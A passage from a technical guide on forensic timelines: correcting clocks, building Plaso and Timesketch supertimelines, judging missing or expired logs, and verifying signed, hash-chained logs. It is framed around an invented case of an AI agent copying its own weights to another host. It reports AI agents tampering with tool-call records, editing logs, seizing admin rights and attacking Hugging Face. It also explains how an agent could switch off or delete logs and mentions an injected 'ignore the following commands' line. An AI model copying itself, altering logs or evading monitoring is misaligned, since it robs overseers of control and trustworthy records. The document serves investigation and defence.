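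Suppose an agent produces one message a minute, from message 100 at 10:00 to message 140 at 10:40. A reset then returns it to its state at message 120 and erases messages 121 to 140. The agent writes a new message 121 at 10:41 and reaches a new message 140 at 11:00. The saved transcript now has 40 steps for 60 minutes, so interpolation spaces the messages a minute and a half apart. This places message 120 at 10:30, ten minutes too late, and the new message 121 at 10:31:30, nearly ten minutes too early. If the agent gave the copy command during the lost 20 minutes, host B may hold the weights even though the surviving transcript contains no copy command.

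A harness that keeps both versions can cause a different error. The transcript then has two messages numbered 121, one from 10:21 and one from 10:41. A program that sorts the messages by number mixes the two attempts, and may put a load from the second attempt before a copy from the first. The check for anchors that contradict the order of messages would then discard correct times because they conflict with this wrong order.

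Wijk and colleagues may have encountered such a transcript. One agent seemed to have tampered with its tool calls long before the other agents did, and before the message board existed. They think this is wrong and suggest that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event was not tampering.

They adjusted their method for resets, but OpenAI redacted the details, so other investigators can't reuse the adjustment. Investigators could reasonably split the transcript at each reset and interpolate separately on either side. They would first have to find the resets, which may show up in the container software's records or as background processes that all stop at once. Each part needs its own anchors. In the example, if the container software recorded the reset at 10:40, the investigator would know that the new message 121 came after that time, but would still need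 an anchor near message 120 to date that message to 10:20.

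## How is a supertimeline built from these records?

The investigators have corrected the clocks and dated the transcript, but their records are still in separate logs and other files, in many formats. To compare the records, they extract the events from each file and merge them into one chronological list, called a supertimeline.

### From file times to supertimelines

The first forensic timelines listed only file-system times, such as when each file was last changed or read. A tool called mactime produced such lists. Programmers later wrote tools for other sources, such as the Windows registry, but each usually read a single format, according to SANS's *artifact timeline creation and analysis tool release log2timeline*. Kristinn Guðjónsson wrote log2timeline to read many formats and combine the results. In *Mastering the Super Timeline With log2timeline*, Guðjónsson (2010) argued that investigators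 who rely on file-system times miss important events stored inside files, some of which may be on other devices, such as a firewall.

On host B in the invented case, file-system timestamps could show when the weight files arrived, but not the login used to transfer them or the server process that opened them. A file system also keeps only the latest timestamp of each kind, so a new access time replaces the old one, while a log normally keeps both events.

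Guðjónsson wrote the original program in Perl. Its successor, Plaso, is a free set of Python tools. One of them, still called log2timeline, extracts the events, pinfo summarises them, and psort filters, sorts and exports them. Investigators can then import the result into Timesketch, an open-source web application in which several people can search the same timeline, tag rows and comment on them.

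Investigators still have to infer what happened from the finished list. *SoK: Timeline based event reconstruction for digital forensics* (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025) describes event reconstruction as an attempt to infer past activities from digital artifacts, and a supertimeline is the material for that inference. The paper begins by harmonising the field's terminology, because studies had used terms such as "event" differently. Plaso's *Scribbles about events* calls a single line in a system log a source-level event, and a user's login, which may leave many such lines, a higher-level event. The allegation that an AI copied itself is about higher-level events, but the rows of a supertimeline are source-level events.

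### Running Plaso on host B

The investigators should first save the data that host B would lose if it were switched off, including the list of running processes, the files each has mapped, GPU memory use, and the time on host B's clock alongside the time on a reliable one. They then make an image of the disk, which is a complete copy in one file, and compute a hash of the image and of every log they collected elsewhere. If the hashes still match a month later, nobody has changed the evidence since the investigators collected it, but somebody could have changed it before then. The investigators run their tools on a second copy of the image and leave the first alone.

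Suppose the invented copy took place on Tuesday 15 September 2026. These three commands do most of the work:

```
log2timeline.py --storage-file hostB.plaso hostB.raw
pinfo.py -v hostB.plaso
psort.py -o dynamic -w hostB.csv hostB.plaso "date > '2026-09-14 23:45:00' and date < '2026-09-15 02:00:00'"
```

The first command reads the disk image, hostB.raw, and saves the events in a storage file. log2timeline identifies the operating system, chooses a set of parsers (components that each read one format) and goes through every file. In an example in Plaso's *Using log2timeline.py*, a Windows XP computer yields 499,347 events in about five minutes. If the disk has several partitions, the program prompts the user to choose which to process. Choosing "all" is safest, because people often keep large models on a separate partition. The program can also compute the hash of each file, so the investigators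 can compare the weight files on host B with those on host A without a separate tool.

The second command, pinfo, shows what log2timeline did. An investigator should run it before reading any events, because a supertimeline doesn't show what is missing. The first thing to check is the number of events from each parser. If host B had auditing switched on but pinfo shows no events from the audit log, something went wrong during collection or extraction.

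Plaso's *Using pinfo.py* includes an example of a warning that the program could not read the month in a line of a system log. Such a line does not become a dated event, so if it recorded the agent's login, only the warning would show that the line existed. The verbose output of pinfo.py also gives the preferred time zone, normally UTC, which can be wrong for a log that host B wrote in local time.

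Another option compares two storage files, for example after a second extraction from the same image. It compares only the counts of events, tags and warnings, so it can report two files as identical even if their events differ.

The third command exports the events between two times. Plaso gives all times in UTC by default. It also merges events it considers duplicates, unless the investigator adds the option -a. The times in the filter refer to host B's uncorrected clock, so the range needs a generous margin. Even then, the filter leaves out any older modification times that the copying tool carried over from host A. Such times help establish where the files came from.

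psort can also export a slice around one moment, by default five minutes on either side. This would be too short here. Host B logged the agent's login at 00:00:52 and the last weight file got its final name at 00:08:34, so a default slice around the login would end nearly three minutes before the copy did. An investigator who saw only that slice might think the transfer had failed.

The exported times can also look more precise than they are. Host B's login log may record whole seconds, but the standard output shows microseconds, so 00:00:52 becomes 00:00:52.000000. According to Plaso's *Output and formatting*, the option `--dynamic-time` makes psort show each time only to the precision its source recorded.

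psort can write straight into Timesketch's database as well. That is convenient for a single machine, but the rows then arrive with host B's clock error. With a CSV file, the investigators can add the corrections before they import it.

### Records that need converting

The Timesketch documentation recommends using Plaso to turn raw data into a timeline where possible, so that Timesketch doesn't have to duplicate Plaso's parsers. Plaso can parse quite a lot of the records in the invented case. Its parsers for JSON-L logs, which have one structured record per line, include ones for Amazon's CloudTrail, the equivalent logs from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and the Docker container software. The Docker parsers extract the times when a container started and stopped, and each line of output that Docker saved. If the inference server on host B ran in a Docker container, its messages about loading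 the weights could appear in the supertimeline with the container's ID.

A supported log may still need preparation. Amazon normally delivers CloudTrail files as one JSON object containing a list of entries, so investigators may have to split the list into lines first.

The same set includes no parsers for agent transcripts, GPU telemetry or flow records, so investigators usually have to write a short script to turn each source into dated rows. Their choices in these scripts affect what the timeline can show.

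For a transcript, the script should create one row for each tool call and another for its result, and keep the call identifier that links them. JSON-L suits transcripts better than CSV because commands often contain commas, quotation marks and line breaks. The old log2timeline CSV format is especially unsuitable because it can change what a command means. According to Forensics Wiki's *L2t csv*, it doesn't allow commas inside a field and typically replaces them with spaces.

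An undated action must get an estimated time or stay out of the merged timeline. Plaso sets the time of undated events to zero, which represents the start of 1970. A script that did the same would put the copy command at the top of the timeline, 56 years before the files arrived.

GPU telemetry produces too many readings to give each one a row. One card with a reading every 30 seconds produces 2,880 readings a day, and a server with eight cards produces 161,280 in a week. Almost all of them show that nothing changed. The script can create rows only for large changes in memory, power or utilisation, as long as each row also includes the time of the previous reading. The change could have happened at any point between the two readings, so investigators need both times. They should also keep the full set of readings in case the threshold for a large change was wrong.

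A flow record needs two rows in the supertimeline, one for the first packet and one for the last. The number of bytes goes in its own column so that an investigator can add it up across several flows.

### The format of a row

Timesketch requires three fields and accepts any number of others:

- message, a description of the event
- datetime, the date and time in the international format ISO 8601
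- timestamp_desc, an explanation of what the time refers to, such as "file created"

psort's default format already includes all three. Other exports may use different column names, and until August 2022 Timesketch simply failed to import such a file. *Timesketch, Header Mapping for CSV imports* (2022) describes the problem with a network capture exported from Wireshark, a program for examining traffic.

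These four invented rows come from different records and have extra fields for the original time, the correction, the error and the source:

| message | datetime | timestamp_desc | original_time | correction_s | earliest | latest | source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent calls rsync to copy weights to host B | 2026-09-15T00:00:07+00:00 | Tool call (estimated) | none | none | 00:00:06 | 00:00:08 | Host A, transcript, line 212 |
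| Login on host B with the agent's key | 2026-09-15T00:00:08+00:00 | Login accepted | 00:00:52 | −44 | 00:00:06 | 00:00:09 | Host B, auth.log, line 1873 |
| 56 GB sent from host A to host B | 2026-09-15T00:07:50+00:00 | Last packet | 00:07:50 | 0 | 00:07:49 | 00:07:52 | Router, flow record 90417 |
| GPU memory in use: 72 GB; previous reading 0 GB at 00:14:00 | 2026-09-15T00:13:46+00:00 | Reading taken | 00:14:30 | −44 | 00:13:45 | 00:13:48 | Host B, GPU log, line 1709 |

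The transcript row has no original time, so its datetime comes from host A's audit entry for the same command. The error has two columns because it isn't always symmetrical. For example, the login could have happened up to two seconds before the best estimate but only up to one second after it. The source column is precise enough for someone else to find the original record.

The datetime in the last row is when the reading took place, not when the memory filled up. The memory filled up at some point after the previous reading, which host B took at 00:14:00 by its own clock. In corrected time, that was between 00:13:15 and 00:13:48. The investigators inferred this higher-level event, so they should enter it, with its wider interval, as a separate row and label it as an inference.

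Timesketch also accepts a column called timestamp, which expresses the time as one large number. A user reported on the project's GitHub page that earlier versions accepted seconds in this column but that only microseconds now worked. If software reads seconds as microseconds, the login on 15 September 2026 will appear at about half past midnight on 1 January 1970. The two columns can also disagree, as in the sample row in the Timesketch documentation, where the datetime is in July 2015 but the timestamp is in March 2012. A script should calculate both from the same value.

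### Why the correction has its own field

Timesketch orders rows by their datetime field, so that field has to contain the corrected time for rows from several machines to appear in a sensible order. The original log time and the correction should stay in separate fields, and the script calculates the datetime from them.

Keeping each correction separate from the recorded time matters most when the investigators change their minds about a clock. If they discover that the time service had corrected host B's clock shortly before midnight, they can change −44 to 0 in all the affected rows and import the timeline again. If they had saved only the corrected times, they would have to work out which times someone had already corrected. A colleague who didn't know about the first correction might subtract 44 seconds again and put the login at 23:59:24 on Monday.

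The original time also makes the row easy to check. A search of host B's log for 00:00:52 will find the login, but a search for 00:00:08 will find nothing, or possibly a different login.

Investigators also need to know which clock produced each timestamp, since it may not be the clock of the machine where the event happened. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) distinguishes event time, when a sensor on the machine reports that something happened, from observation time, when the record reached the system that analyses it. The distinction is easy to miss with GPU telemetry, because a central monitoring server that collects the readings often timestamps them with its own clock. Subtracting host B's 44 seconds from such a reading would introduce an error. If the source doesn't make the clock obvious, the timeline needs another column to record it.

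### One event, many rows

In the invented case, a single copy can produce more than 50 rows. If the model is stored in 12 files and the file system keeps four timestamps for each, the files alone can account for 48. psort outputs fewer rows when several of a file's timestamps are identical. The copy command may appear in both the transcript and host A's audit log, and the transfer in both host B's login log and the router's flow records. Plaso doesn't support events with a duration, so an activity that lasts nearly eight minutes needs separate rows for its start and end.

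These 50 rows are useful but not all independent, because 48 of them are file times from one file system on one computer. A wrong clock or an intruder with administrator rights could affect all 48. The router's record comes from a different machine that somebody else controls, so it adds more than another dozen file times would.

An investigator can group rows that appear to describe the same event by giving them the same value in an extra column, such as "copy-1", and then search for that value in Timesketch. The grouping is a judgement, so a comment should state the join key that supports it, such as the source port that appears in both the login entry and the flow record. Otherwise, rows from a second copying attempt an hour later could end up in the same group without anybody noticing.

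### What a sorted list conceals

A sorted list puts every row before or after every other row, even when their event intervals overlap and the order can't be determined from the clocks. Heinzl and Nissl express this overlap test as a minimum gap between two timestamps, which must differ by more than the sum of the clocks' maximum errors.

In a variant of the invented case, the operator stops the agent on host A at 00:12:57.5, and an inference server starts on host B at 00:12:58.0. Both times are corrected, but each clock could still be wrong by up to one second, so the times would have to differ by more than two seconds to establish which event came first. The agent may have started the server itself just before the operator stopped it. The sorted list puts the stop first, which would suggest instead that somebody else started the server or that the agent had left a script behind.

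The earliest and latest columns can prevent this mistake, but people scrolling through thousands of rows will look mostly at the datetime. A script can compare the intervals of the most important rows and tag those that overlap with a row from another clock. Investigators can then look for causal evidence, such as the ID of the process that started the server.

This problem is part of a wider weakness in the field. Vanini, Breitinger and Hargreaves (2023) note that researchers have put much work into extracting and interpreting timestamps but less into assessing how reliable the timestamps are. Investigators using Plaso, too, have to add the error columns themselves.

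### Using AI to analyse the timeline

Forensic timelines may have millions of entries (Adila, Studiawan and Breitinger, 2026, *Forensic Event Reconstruction With Process Mining*), too many for any investigator to read. Filters help only if the investigator knows what to search for. Several groups have therefore used AI models to find the relevant rows or interpret them.

Google's Sec-Gemini agent works inside Timesketch. Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer presented it in *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (2025) as a way to find and explain signs of a break-in without a predefined list of attack patterns. They tested it on data from 100 real compromised systems and reported "high recall and precision" in finding individual log records that belonged to an attack. Recall is the share of attack records that the agent finds, and precision is the share of the records it flags that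 belong to an attack. Their summary of the talk gives no figures for either.

The figures matter because a single record can decide a case. Suppose 40 of 500,000 rows are relevant and the agent has 90% recall. It will miss four, and one of those might be the only request log entry that shows the copied model produced an answer. Low precision would do less harm, since a person can quickly dismiss a few dozen irrelevant rows.

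Good results on compromised systems may also not carry over to cases of alleged self-copying. In the invented case, the agent logs in with a valid key and uses only standard tools, so a system that looks for signs of an attack could fail to flag any of its actions unless the investigator specifies which files and processes matter.

A shared test would make it easier to compare such systems. In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) propose one for timeline analysis by language models and try it with ChatGPT. They conclude that their method can evaluate such analysis effectively, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT's analysis is good enough to rely on.

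Investigators can trust a model's work much more when it is easy to check. Hugging Face used open-weight models to decipher the intruding agent's payloads, and the results of that work are easy to check. A wrong encryption key usually produces gibberish, and if the key is right, a person can repeat the decryption with ordinary software. A model's explanation of why an agent ran a command is harder to check, because a wrong explanation can be as fluent as the right one and no program can test it.

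METR's investigation of the same attack relied on AI for this harder kind of work. Wijk and two colleagues had the 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board to analyze, and they spent a total of only six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They estimate that the investigation, including their experiments, used about $400,000 in free API credits. At roughly $300 per transcript, few investigators could afford to work this way on a similar scale.

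Despite the money spent, the classifier that sorted the board's messages still made errors. It was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer directly from attempts to tamper with logs, so Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories in their chart. Merging them was sensible for a chart of overall activity, but it would not work in a case that depended on whether an agent had altered a log.

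Some misunderstandings lasted for weeks. Wijk and colleagues initially thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, meant a phase of one of the agents' large projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, which began on 15 August, more than two weeks after the first. An error like this can distort a whole timeline, because investigators read references to one agent as references to a period of work that may involve many. The name usually belonged to an agent that had coordinated much of the others' work.

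The invented case is far smaller, with one transcript and a few machines, so a person can read every row that the conclusion depends on. AI is most useful there for suggesting which rows those might be. The investigators should require the model to give the source and line number for each claim, then check the original records themselves. An AI agent wrote much of the transcript, so it could contain text such as "ignore the following commands", which a model analysing it might treat as an instruction.

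If there are too many rows to check individually, investigators can check a random sample. But a sample of the rows the reviewing AI flagged can't reveal what it missed. To measure that, investigators can load a model on a test machine, add the resulting records to a copy of the timeline, and see whether the reviewing AI finds them.

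## What can be concluded when records are missing, expired or altered?

In a variant of the invented case, the investigators search the finished supertimeline for signs that the copy was loaded on host B. They find no record of an inference server starting or GPU memory use rising. Perhaps nobody loaded the copy, but the records of a load may also have disappeared or never existed.

An event can be missing from a timeline for several reasons:

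- Nothing logged it. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, automatically records operations such as creating a virtual machine, but records operations inside a resource, such as a request to a database, only if the customer sets this up.
- Sampling left it out.
- The record expired, and the software deleted it on schedule.
- A crash or reset destroyed it. A container that restarts from a clean image normally loses any log stored only inside it.
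- Somebody has the record but did not hand it over, perhaps to protect customers' data or because a search missed it.
- A person or an agent deleted or changed it.

Sampling is more likely to hide a short connection than a large copy. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* says that Google builds flow records from a sample of packets, at a rate customers can't set, and that some configurations then discard half of the entries by default. The 54 GB copy would still show up. It takes about 7.7 minutes, which at the default of one entry every five seconds produces about 92 entries, and about 46 of those would remain. A two-second login might produce only one entry, with at best an even chance of being kept.

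Sampling and expiry usually don't depend on what an event was, so investigators can often calculate the chance that either removed the record of a load. They can't do this for withholding or tampering, because somebody may have targeted that record.

### How long records last

Expiry is the easiest of these causes to check because the default retention periods are public. Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines, has the shortest period in the table below. It deletes its records of events, such as a container starting, after an hour. Prometheus, which many clusters use to store GPU readings, keeps them for 15 days.

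Cloud providers keep their management logs for longer. Amazon's cloud, AWS, keeps them for 90 days, according to its *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Google Cloud keeps its equivalent for 400 days, and customers can't change that. Customers who send their AWS flow records to the CloudWatch Logs service may have them for years because, according to AWS's *What is Amazon CloudWatch Logs?*, the service keeps logs indefinitely by default. The last column shows when a record from the night of the invented copy, 15 September 2026, would disappear.

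| Record | Default retention | Gone by |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes events | 1 hour | The same night |
| Microsoft Entra sign-in and audit logs | 7 days (free) or 30 days (paid) | 22 September or 15 October 2026 |
| Prometheus metrics | 15 days | 30 September 2026 |
| Google Cloud Data Access audit logs | 30 days | 15 October 2026 |
| Google Cloud flow logs | 30 days, if switched on | 15 October 2026 |
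| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days | 14 December 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure activity log | 90 days | 14 December 2026 |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity audit logs | 400 days | 20 October 2027 |
| AWS flow logs in CloudWatch Logs | No expiry | Never |
| Azure flow logs | Set by the customer, in its own storage account | Depends on the setting |
| Linux journal | No time limit; up to 10% of the disk, at most 4 GB | Depends on how much the host logs |

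If the investigation began on 6 October, three weeks after the copy, the Kubernetes events and Prometheus metrics would already be gone. Losing the metrics would probably matter most, because GPU readings provide most of the evidence about loading.

The Linux journal deletes its oldest entries when it reaches its size limit. With a 4 GB limit, a server that writes 50 MB a day has about 80 days of entries, but a server with a failing program that writes 2 GB of errors a day has only two. On some machines the journal exists only in memory, so a restart erases it.

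After saving the contents of host B's memory, investigators should copy the Kubernetes events and the harness's own logs, which OpenClaw deletes after 24 hours. The journal, GPU metrics and sign-in logs come next. Cloud audit logs can usually wait a few days, but not until the lawyers have agreed on the scope of the investigation. Fortuna warns in *When the AI lies to its own logs* that in many deployments the relevant data expires within 7 to 30 days, while legal teams are still working out that scope. The post gives no source for this range, but the range fits several rows of the table. Any requests for other companies' logs should go out on the first day, because those logs are expiring too.

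Azure's activity log needs particular care if host B was a rented Azure machine because, according to Microsoft, no other log records who created a resource.

A search can come back empty for reasons other than an expired record. AWS's event history covers one account and one region at a time, so if the agent rented host B in Ireland, a search of the Virginia region would not show the rental. The history also never includes data events, such as reads and writes of stored files, even if the customer logs them elsewhere.

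### How to spot a gap

Some logs number their entries. Linux, for example, gives each audit event a serial number, which rises until the next restart. If host B's audit log jumps from 88,410 to 88,457, as many as 46 events are missing. Somebody may have deleted them, or the machine may have been too overloaded to write them. But if the missing entries were the last ones in the log, there would be no gap in the numbering.

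When records are made at regular intervals, investigators can tell whether any are missing because they know how many to expect. Suppose host B should have a reading every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour, but has only 97 for the hour after the copy. If the 23 missing readings were consecutive, they leave a gap of about 12 minutes, long enough for a server to load the model, answer several questions and exit. If they were scattered, each gap lasts about a minute, and a server that kept the model loaded for longer than that would still appear in the readings.

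AWS's *Flow log records* lists a status of NODATA for periods when a network interface had no traffic, and SKIPDATA for periods when the service skipped some records, for example because it lacked capacity. An hour of NODATA is therefore good evidence that no copy reached host B through that interface in that hour, but an hour of SKIPDATA doesn't show whether one did.

Many logs get an entry only when something happens, so the investigators have to judge whether a gap is unusual. Suppose host B normally logs 30 entries an hour at night but has none for the 20 minutes after the copy. It is better to compare those 20 minutes with the same period on other nights than to calculate the odds as if entries came independently and at random. On that assumption, a given 20 minutes would have no entries only about once in 22,000 times, but real entries come in bursts, which makes long gaps much more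 common.

A gap in messages can also be a clue to what happened. On the evening of 9 July, two days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, one of them warned others to stop a risky experiment after all the agents taking part had stopped posting on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and that no more than four had stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. This is consistent with the experiment having crashed them, but the investigators had no chance to confirm it.

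### When absence is evidence

If investigators find no record of a load, that is evidence against a load only to the extent that they know what share of loads their records would have captured.

If somebody starts a server with a four-bit version of the copied model, asks one question and stops the server, the model might occupy GPU memory for only 20 seconds. If host B takes a reading every 60 seconds and the run begins at a random moment, the readings will miss it two times in three. With readings every 30 seconds, they would miss it one time in three. With 60-second readings, three separate 20-second runs at unrelated times would all be missed about 30% of the time.

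Bayes' rule shows how much a missing record should change the investigators' minds. Let p be the probability they gave to a load before they looked, and c the coverage. If the records never show a load that didn't happen, then after finding none, the probability of a load is:

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the probability that a load happened but does not appear in the records. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no load happened.

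If the investigators start with a 50% probability that the copying happened and then find no record of it, coverage of 95% lowers the probability to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. Coverage of 30% lowers it only to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. The 60-second sampler, which catches a third of the 20-second runs, would lower it to 40%.

The result also depends on how likely a load seemed beforehand. If other evidence already made a load 90% likely, perhaps because the agent had installed an inference server and written a start-up script, the same absence would lower that to 31% if coverage were 95%, but only to 86% if coverage were 30%. An investigator who has no idea what the coverage was can't say which figure applies.

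Investigators can estimate coverage by loading the model repeatedly on a machine set up like host B and counting how many loads leave a record. Even if all 20 test loads leave one, the true coverage could still be as low as about 86%, because at that rate 20 loads in a row would all be recorded about one time in 20. The test loads also have to resemble the one in question, because a server that runs for an hour is much easier to detect than one that runs for 20 seconds.

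Average coverage can also be misleading. A log that covers 95% of a day still misses 72 minutes, which could include the entire hour after the copy.

Two incomplete records can together give good coverage. If the 60-second sampler catches a third of short runs and the audit log catches 90%, both miss only about 7% of short runs, provided their gaps are independent. Often they aren't, because a full disk can stop both, and anyone with administrator rights on host B can switch both off.

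### METR's completeness test

In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues measured how complete their roughly 1,300 transcripts were by checking them against the agents' message board. They drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found a likely agent or a script that the agent had probably written, but not the action itself. It couldn't trace the remaining message to any agent.

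The six show how transcripts lose material. Two came from a stretch of activity that a container reset had erased. Three appeared on the board between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after their likely authors' transcripts ended, so those transcripts had probably been cut short. (The table in the report lists seven such messages, probably because it counts one from a script twice.)

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. The 95% figure is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, since finding one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true untraced share of about 5%. They also estimated that resets had destroyed 3–4% of the agents' activity from after they found the board. Their calculation gave 7.5%, but they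 considered this too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so outsiders can't check the adjustment.

The test also depends on the board being a good record of what happened, so it can't detect an agent that never posted there. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, but agents also exchanged some files through other services. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on a cluster that ran Artifactory, and the investigators' copy of the board dated from 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they couldn't rule it out.

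Their first set of transcripts was much less complete. It held about 285 from the first two visits, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of particular intrusion steps, such as mentions of the vulnerabilities used or of Hugging Face's internal systems. Of 100 random messages they tried to trace, 15 concerned the attack, and they matched only three of those to transcripts in the set. A more detailed search by OpenAI matched six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Because the search had missed some matches, the set was estimated to hold roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

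The way OpenAI selected the transcripts explains most of this. A search for known intrusion steps finds the agents that carried them out, but it can easily miss agents that did research for the attack or passed on instructions. The indicators did include the board's name, so the first search was presumably narrower in other ways. For the third visit, OpenAI simply searched for every transcript from the evaluation that mentioned the board in the relevant week. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, because an agent no longer had to do anything conspicuous to be included.

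If the investigators had looked for some behavior in the first set and found none, that would have been only weak evidence that it never occurred, lowering a 50% estimate that it had occurred to about 41%. That figure assumes the set covered all kinds of behavior equally, but it probably contained most of the agents that used a known vulnerability and few of those that only gave advice.

Measuring how much data was missing helped Wijk and colleagues get access to more of it. On 3 August, they proposed using a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the limitation. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer. After its own test confirmed the low coverage, OpenAI invited them back to analyse a more complete set.

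Investigators can run the same kind of test on host B. They could take 100 long SSH connections from the router's flow records and look for each one in host B's login log. If four have no entry, the log is incomplete, and the times of those four connections show where to look for the gap.

### Records an agent could have changed

Even a complete set of records can contain false ones. Over 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained tool calls that did not match what the computer had executed. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They acknowledge that skilful enough tampering might leave no sign in a transcript, but if this had happened, they would have expected to find some cases of intermediate skill too, and they found none.

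Agents also edited log files that they could reach. This didn't affect the transcripts, because a separate mechanism recorded them. Some agents tried to change earlier transcript entries, apparently without success. Keeping the recorder out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have protected the transcripts from later editing, but it didn't stop false information from entering them.

When records conflict, investigators should give more weight to those the agent couldn't alter. An agent with administrator rights on host B still can't normally change the router's flow records, GPU readings that a monitoring server has already collected, or the login log on a third machine. The provider's management log is even harder to alter. Microsoft doesn't let customers change or delete entries in Azure's activity log, and AWS describes its event history as immutable.

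Credentials for the cloud account pose a greater threat to the records than control of a host. An agent that had them could switch off flow logging before the copy, or delete the trail that stores the customer's long-term audit records. On AWS, though, changes to a trail don't affect the separate event history, where the deletion should appear as a management event. Investigators who look within 90 days could still identify the credential used to delete the trail.

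Forwarding a host's logs to another machine gives them some protection against tampering. If host B forwards each entry within a second, an agent that later deletes its login entry on host B leaves the forwarded copy intact, and the difference between the two logs is strong evidence of tampering. The agent could stop the forwarding first, but then the other machine would stop receiving entries. If host B normally sends a heartbeat every minute, investigators can tell to within a minute when forwarding stopped.

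### What signed, hash-chained logs would prove

A hash-chained log makes tampering easier to detect. Each entry has a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it. If e_n is the content of entry n and H is the hash function, then:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), e_n)

If somebody changes entry 1873, its hash no longer matches, and they have to recompute every later hash to hide the change. They can't hide it this way if the program that writes the log signs the hashes with a secret key, because anyone can check the signatures but only someone with the key can make new ones. If all the hashes and signatures are valid, nobody without the key has changed an entry, reordered the log or removed anything from the middle since the program signed it.

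An agent could still delete the last 50 entries of a hash-chained log, and the remaining chain would be valid. To detect this, the operator has to regularly send the latest hash to a machine that the agent can't reach.

The key needs similar protection, because an agent that gets hold of it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. The Linux journal's optional forward secure sealing limits the damage by replacing the key, every 15 minutes by default, and destroying the old one. An intruder who takes the current key can forge entries from then on, but not entries that the journal sealed with an earlier key.

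A signature also doesn't make an entry true. If host B's clock is 44 seconds fast, its log will show the wrong time for a login, and the signature will still be valid. If a tool call in a transcript doesn't match what the computer executed, signing the transcript only preserves the false version. Investigators would still have to compare the transcript with another record, such as the audit log on host B.

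A chain also cannot contain an event that nobody logged. An optional CloudTrail feature comes closer to proving that an event did not happen. Every hour, it produces a signed file with the hashes of the logs CloudTrail delivered in that hour and a link to the previous signed file. It does so even if there were no logs to deliver, so investigators can tell an hour with no logs from one whose logs are missing. But a program that loads weights already on host B's disk makes no request to the cloud provider, so the hour in which it ran could also have no logs.

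## How does the finished timeline decide whether the copy was loaded?

Once the investigators know how far to trust each record, they can use the timeline to test whether a program loaded the copy. The test has two conditions:

- Order: the earliest possible time at which the load began is later than the latest possible time at which the copy became complete.
- Identity: join keys tie the files that the program loaded to the copy, and not to the original or to another set of the same files.

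If an inference server starts on host B five minutes after the last weight file arrives, that meets the order condition. But somebody may have installed a different model there weeks earlier, with a scheduled job that starts it every night. Or Ollama's log might show that it loaded a file with the same hash as the weights on host A, but on Monday afternoon, hours before the copy. The hash seems to meet the identity condition, but Ollama must have loaded an identical model from elsewhere, perhaps a download like those in Air and colleagues' tests.

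Heinzl and Nissl find the same weakness in ordinary intrusion cases. In their example, a process reads a stored credential on one host, someone logs in to a second host, and data later leave the second host. The audit records establish each event, but not that the login used that credential, that the credential theft came before the login, or that the data came from the first host. An investigator who describes the events as a single attack has assumed all three.

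### Split, renamed and forwarded files

Developers usually split the weights of a large model into several files, called shards. The copy is complete only when the last shard has arrived, so the order condition uses the latest possible arrival time of any shard. This is slightly too strict, because a server could start reading the early shards before the last one arrived and still load the whole model. If the load and the copy seem to overlap, investigators can compare the times shard by shard.

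The identity condition also applies to each shard. If rsync skipped two of twelve shards because host B already had them, a server that loads all twelve has loaded a model only partly copied from host A.

Renaming the files defeats a search by name but doesn't change their hashes or inode numbers. A file system gives each file an inode number, which Linux's audit log records along with a number for the disk. A file keeps its inode number when it is moved within the same file system, but a second copy gets a new one. Investigators can therefore use inode numbers to tell the copy from an identical download on the same machine, which would have the same hash. The file system may reuse the number after a file is deleted, so they also have to check for deletions.

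Converting the weights changes both values. If the agent converts the twelve files into one four-bit file, the only link between them is the process that read the twelve files and wrote the new one.

If the agent sends the weights on to a third machine, host C, investigators have to repeat the test there, using host C's clock and files. They can't infer when the copy on host C became complete from when the one on host B did. The files on host C may have come directly from host A, and investigators would need host C's logins and network flows to find out. For Air and colleagues' chain of four machines, they would have to run the test three times.

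### The invented case in full

Suppose host B is a rented cloud machine where the agent has an account without administrator rights. Host B forwards its audit log to a log server that the agent can't reach. The model is stored in twelve files. The investigators trust both host A's clock and the 44-second correction for host B to within one second. All times in the table are in UTC on 15 September 2026, and every row is invented.

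| Corrected time | Event | Recorded time | Earliest–latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00:07 | Agent calls rsync to copy the weights to host B | none | 00:00:06–00:00:08 | Transcript |
| 00:00:08 | Host B accepts a login with the agent's key, from port 51514 | 00:00:52 | 00:00:06–00:00:09 | Host B, login log |
| 00:07:50 | rsync (process 4412) gives the last weight file its final name | 00:08:34 | 00:07:49–00:07:51 | Host B, audit log |
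| 00:07:50 | Last packet of 56 GB from host A, port 51514 | 00:07:50 | 00:07:49–00:07:52 | Router, flow record |
| 00:09:31 | Malware scanner opens all twelve files | 00:10:15 | 00:09:30–00:09:32 | Host B, audit log |
| 00:12:57 | Agent runs a command that starts vLLM on host B and sends it a test question | none | 00:12:56–00:12:58 | Transcript |
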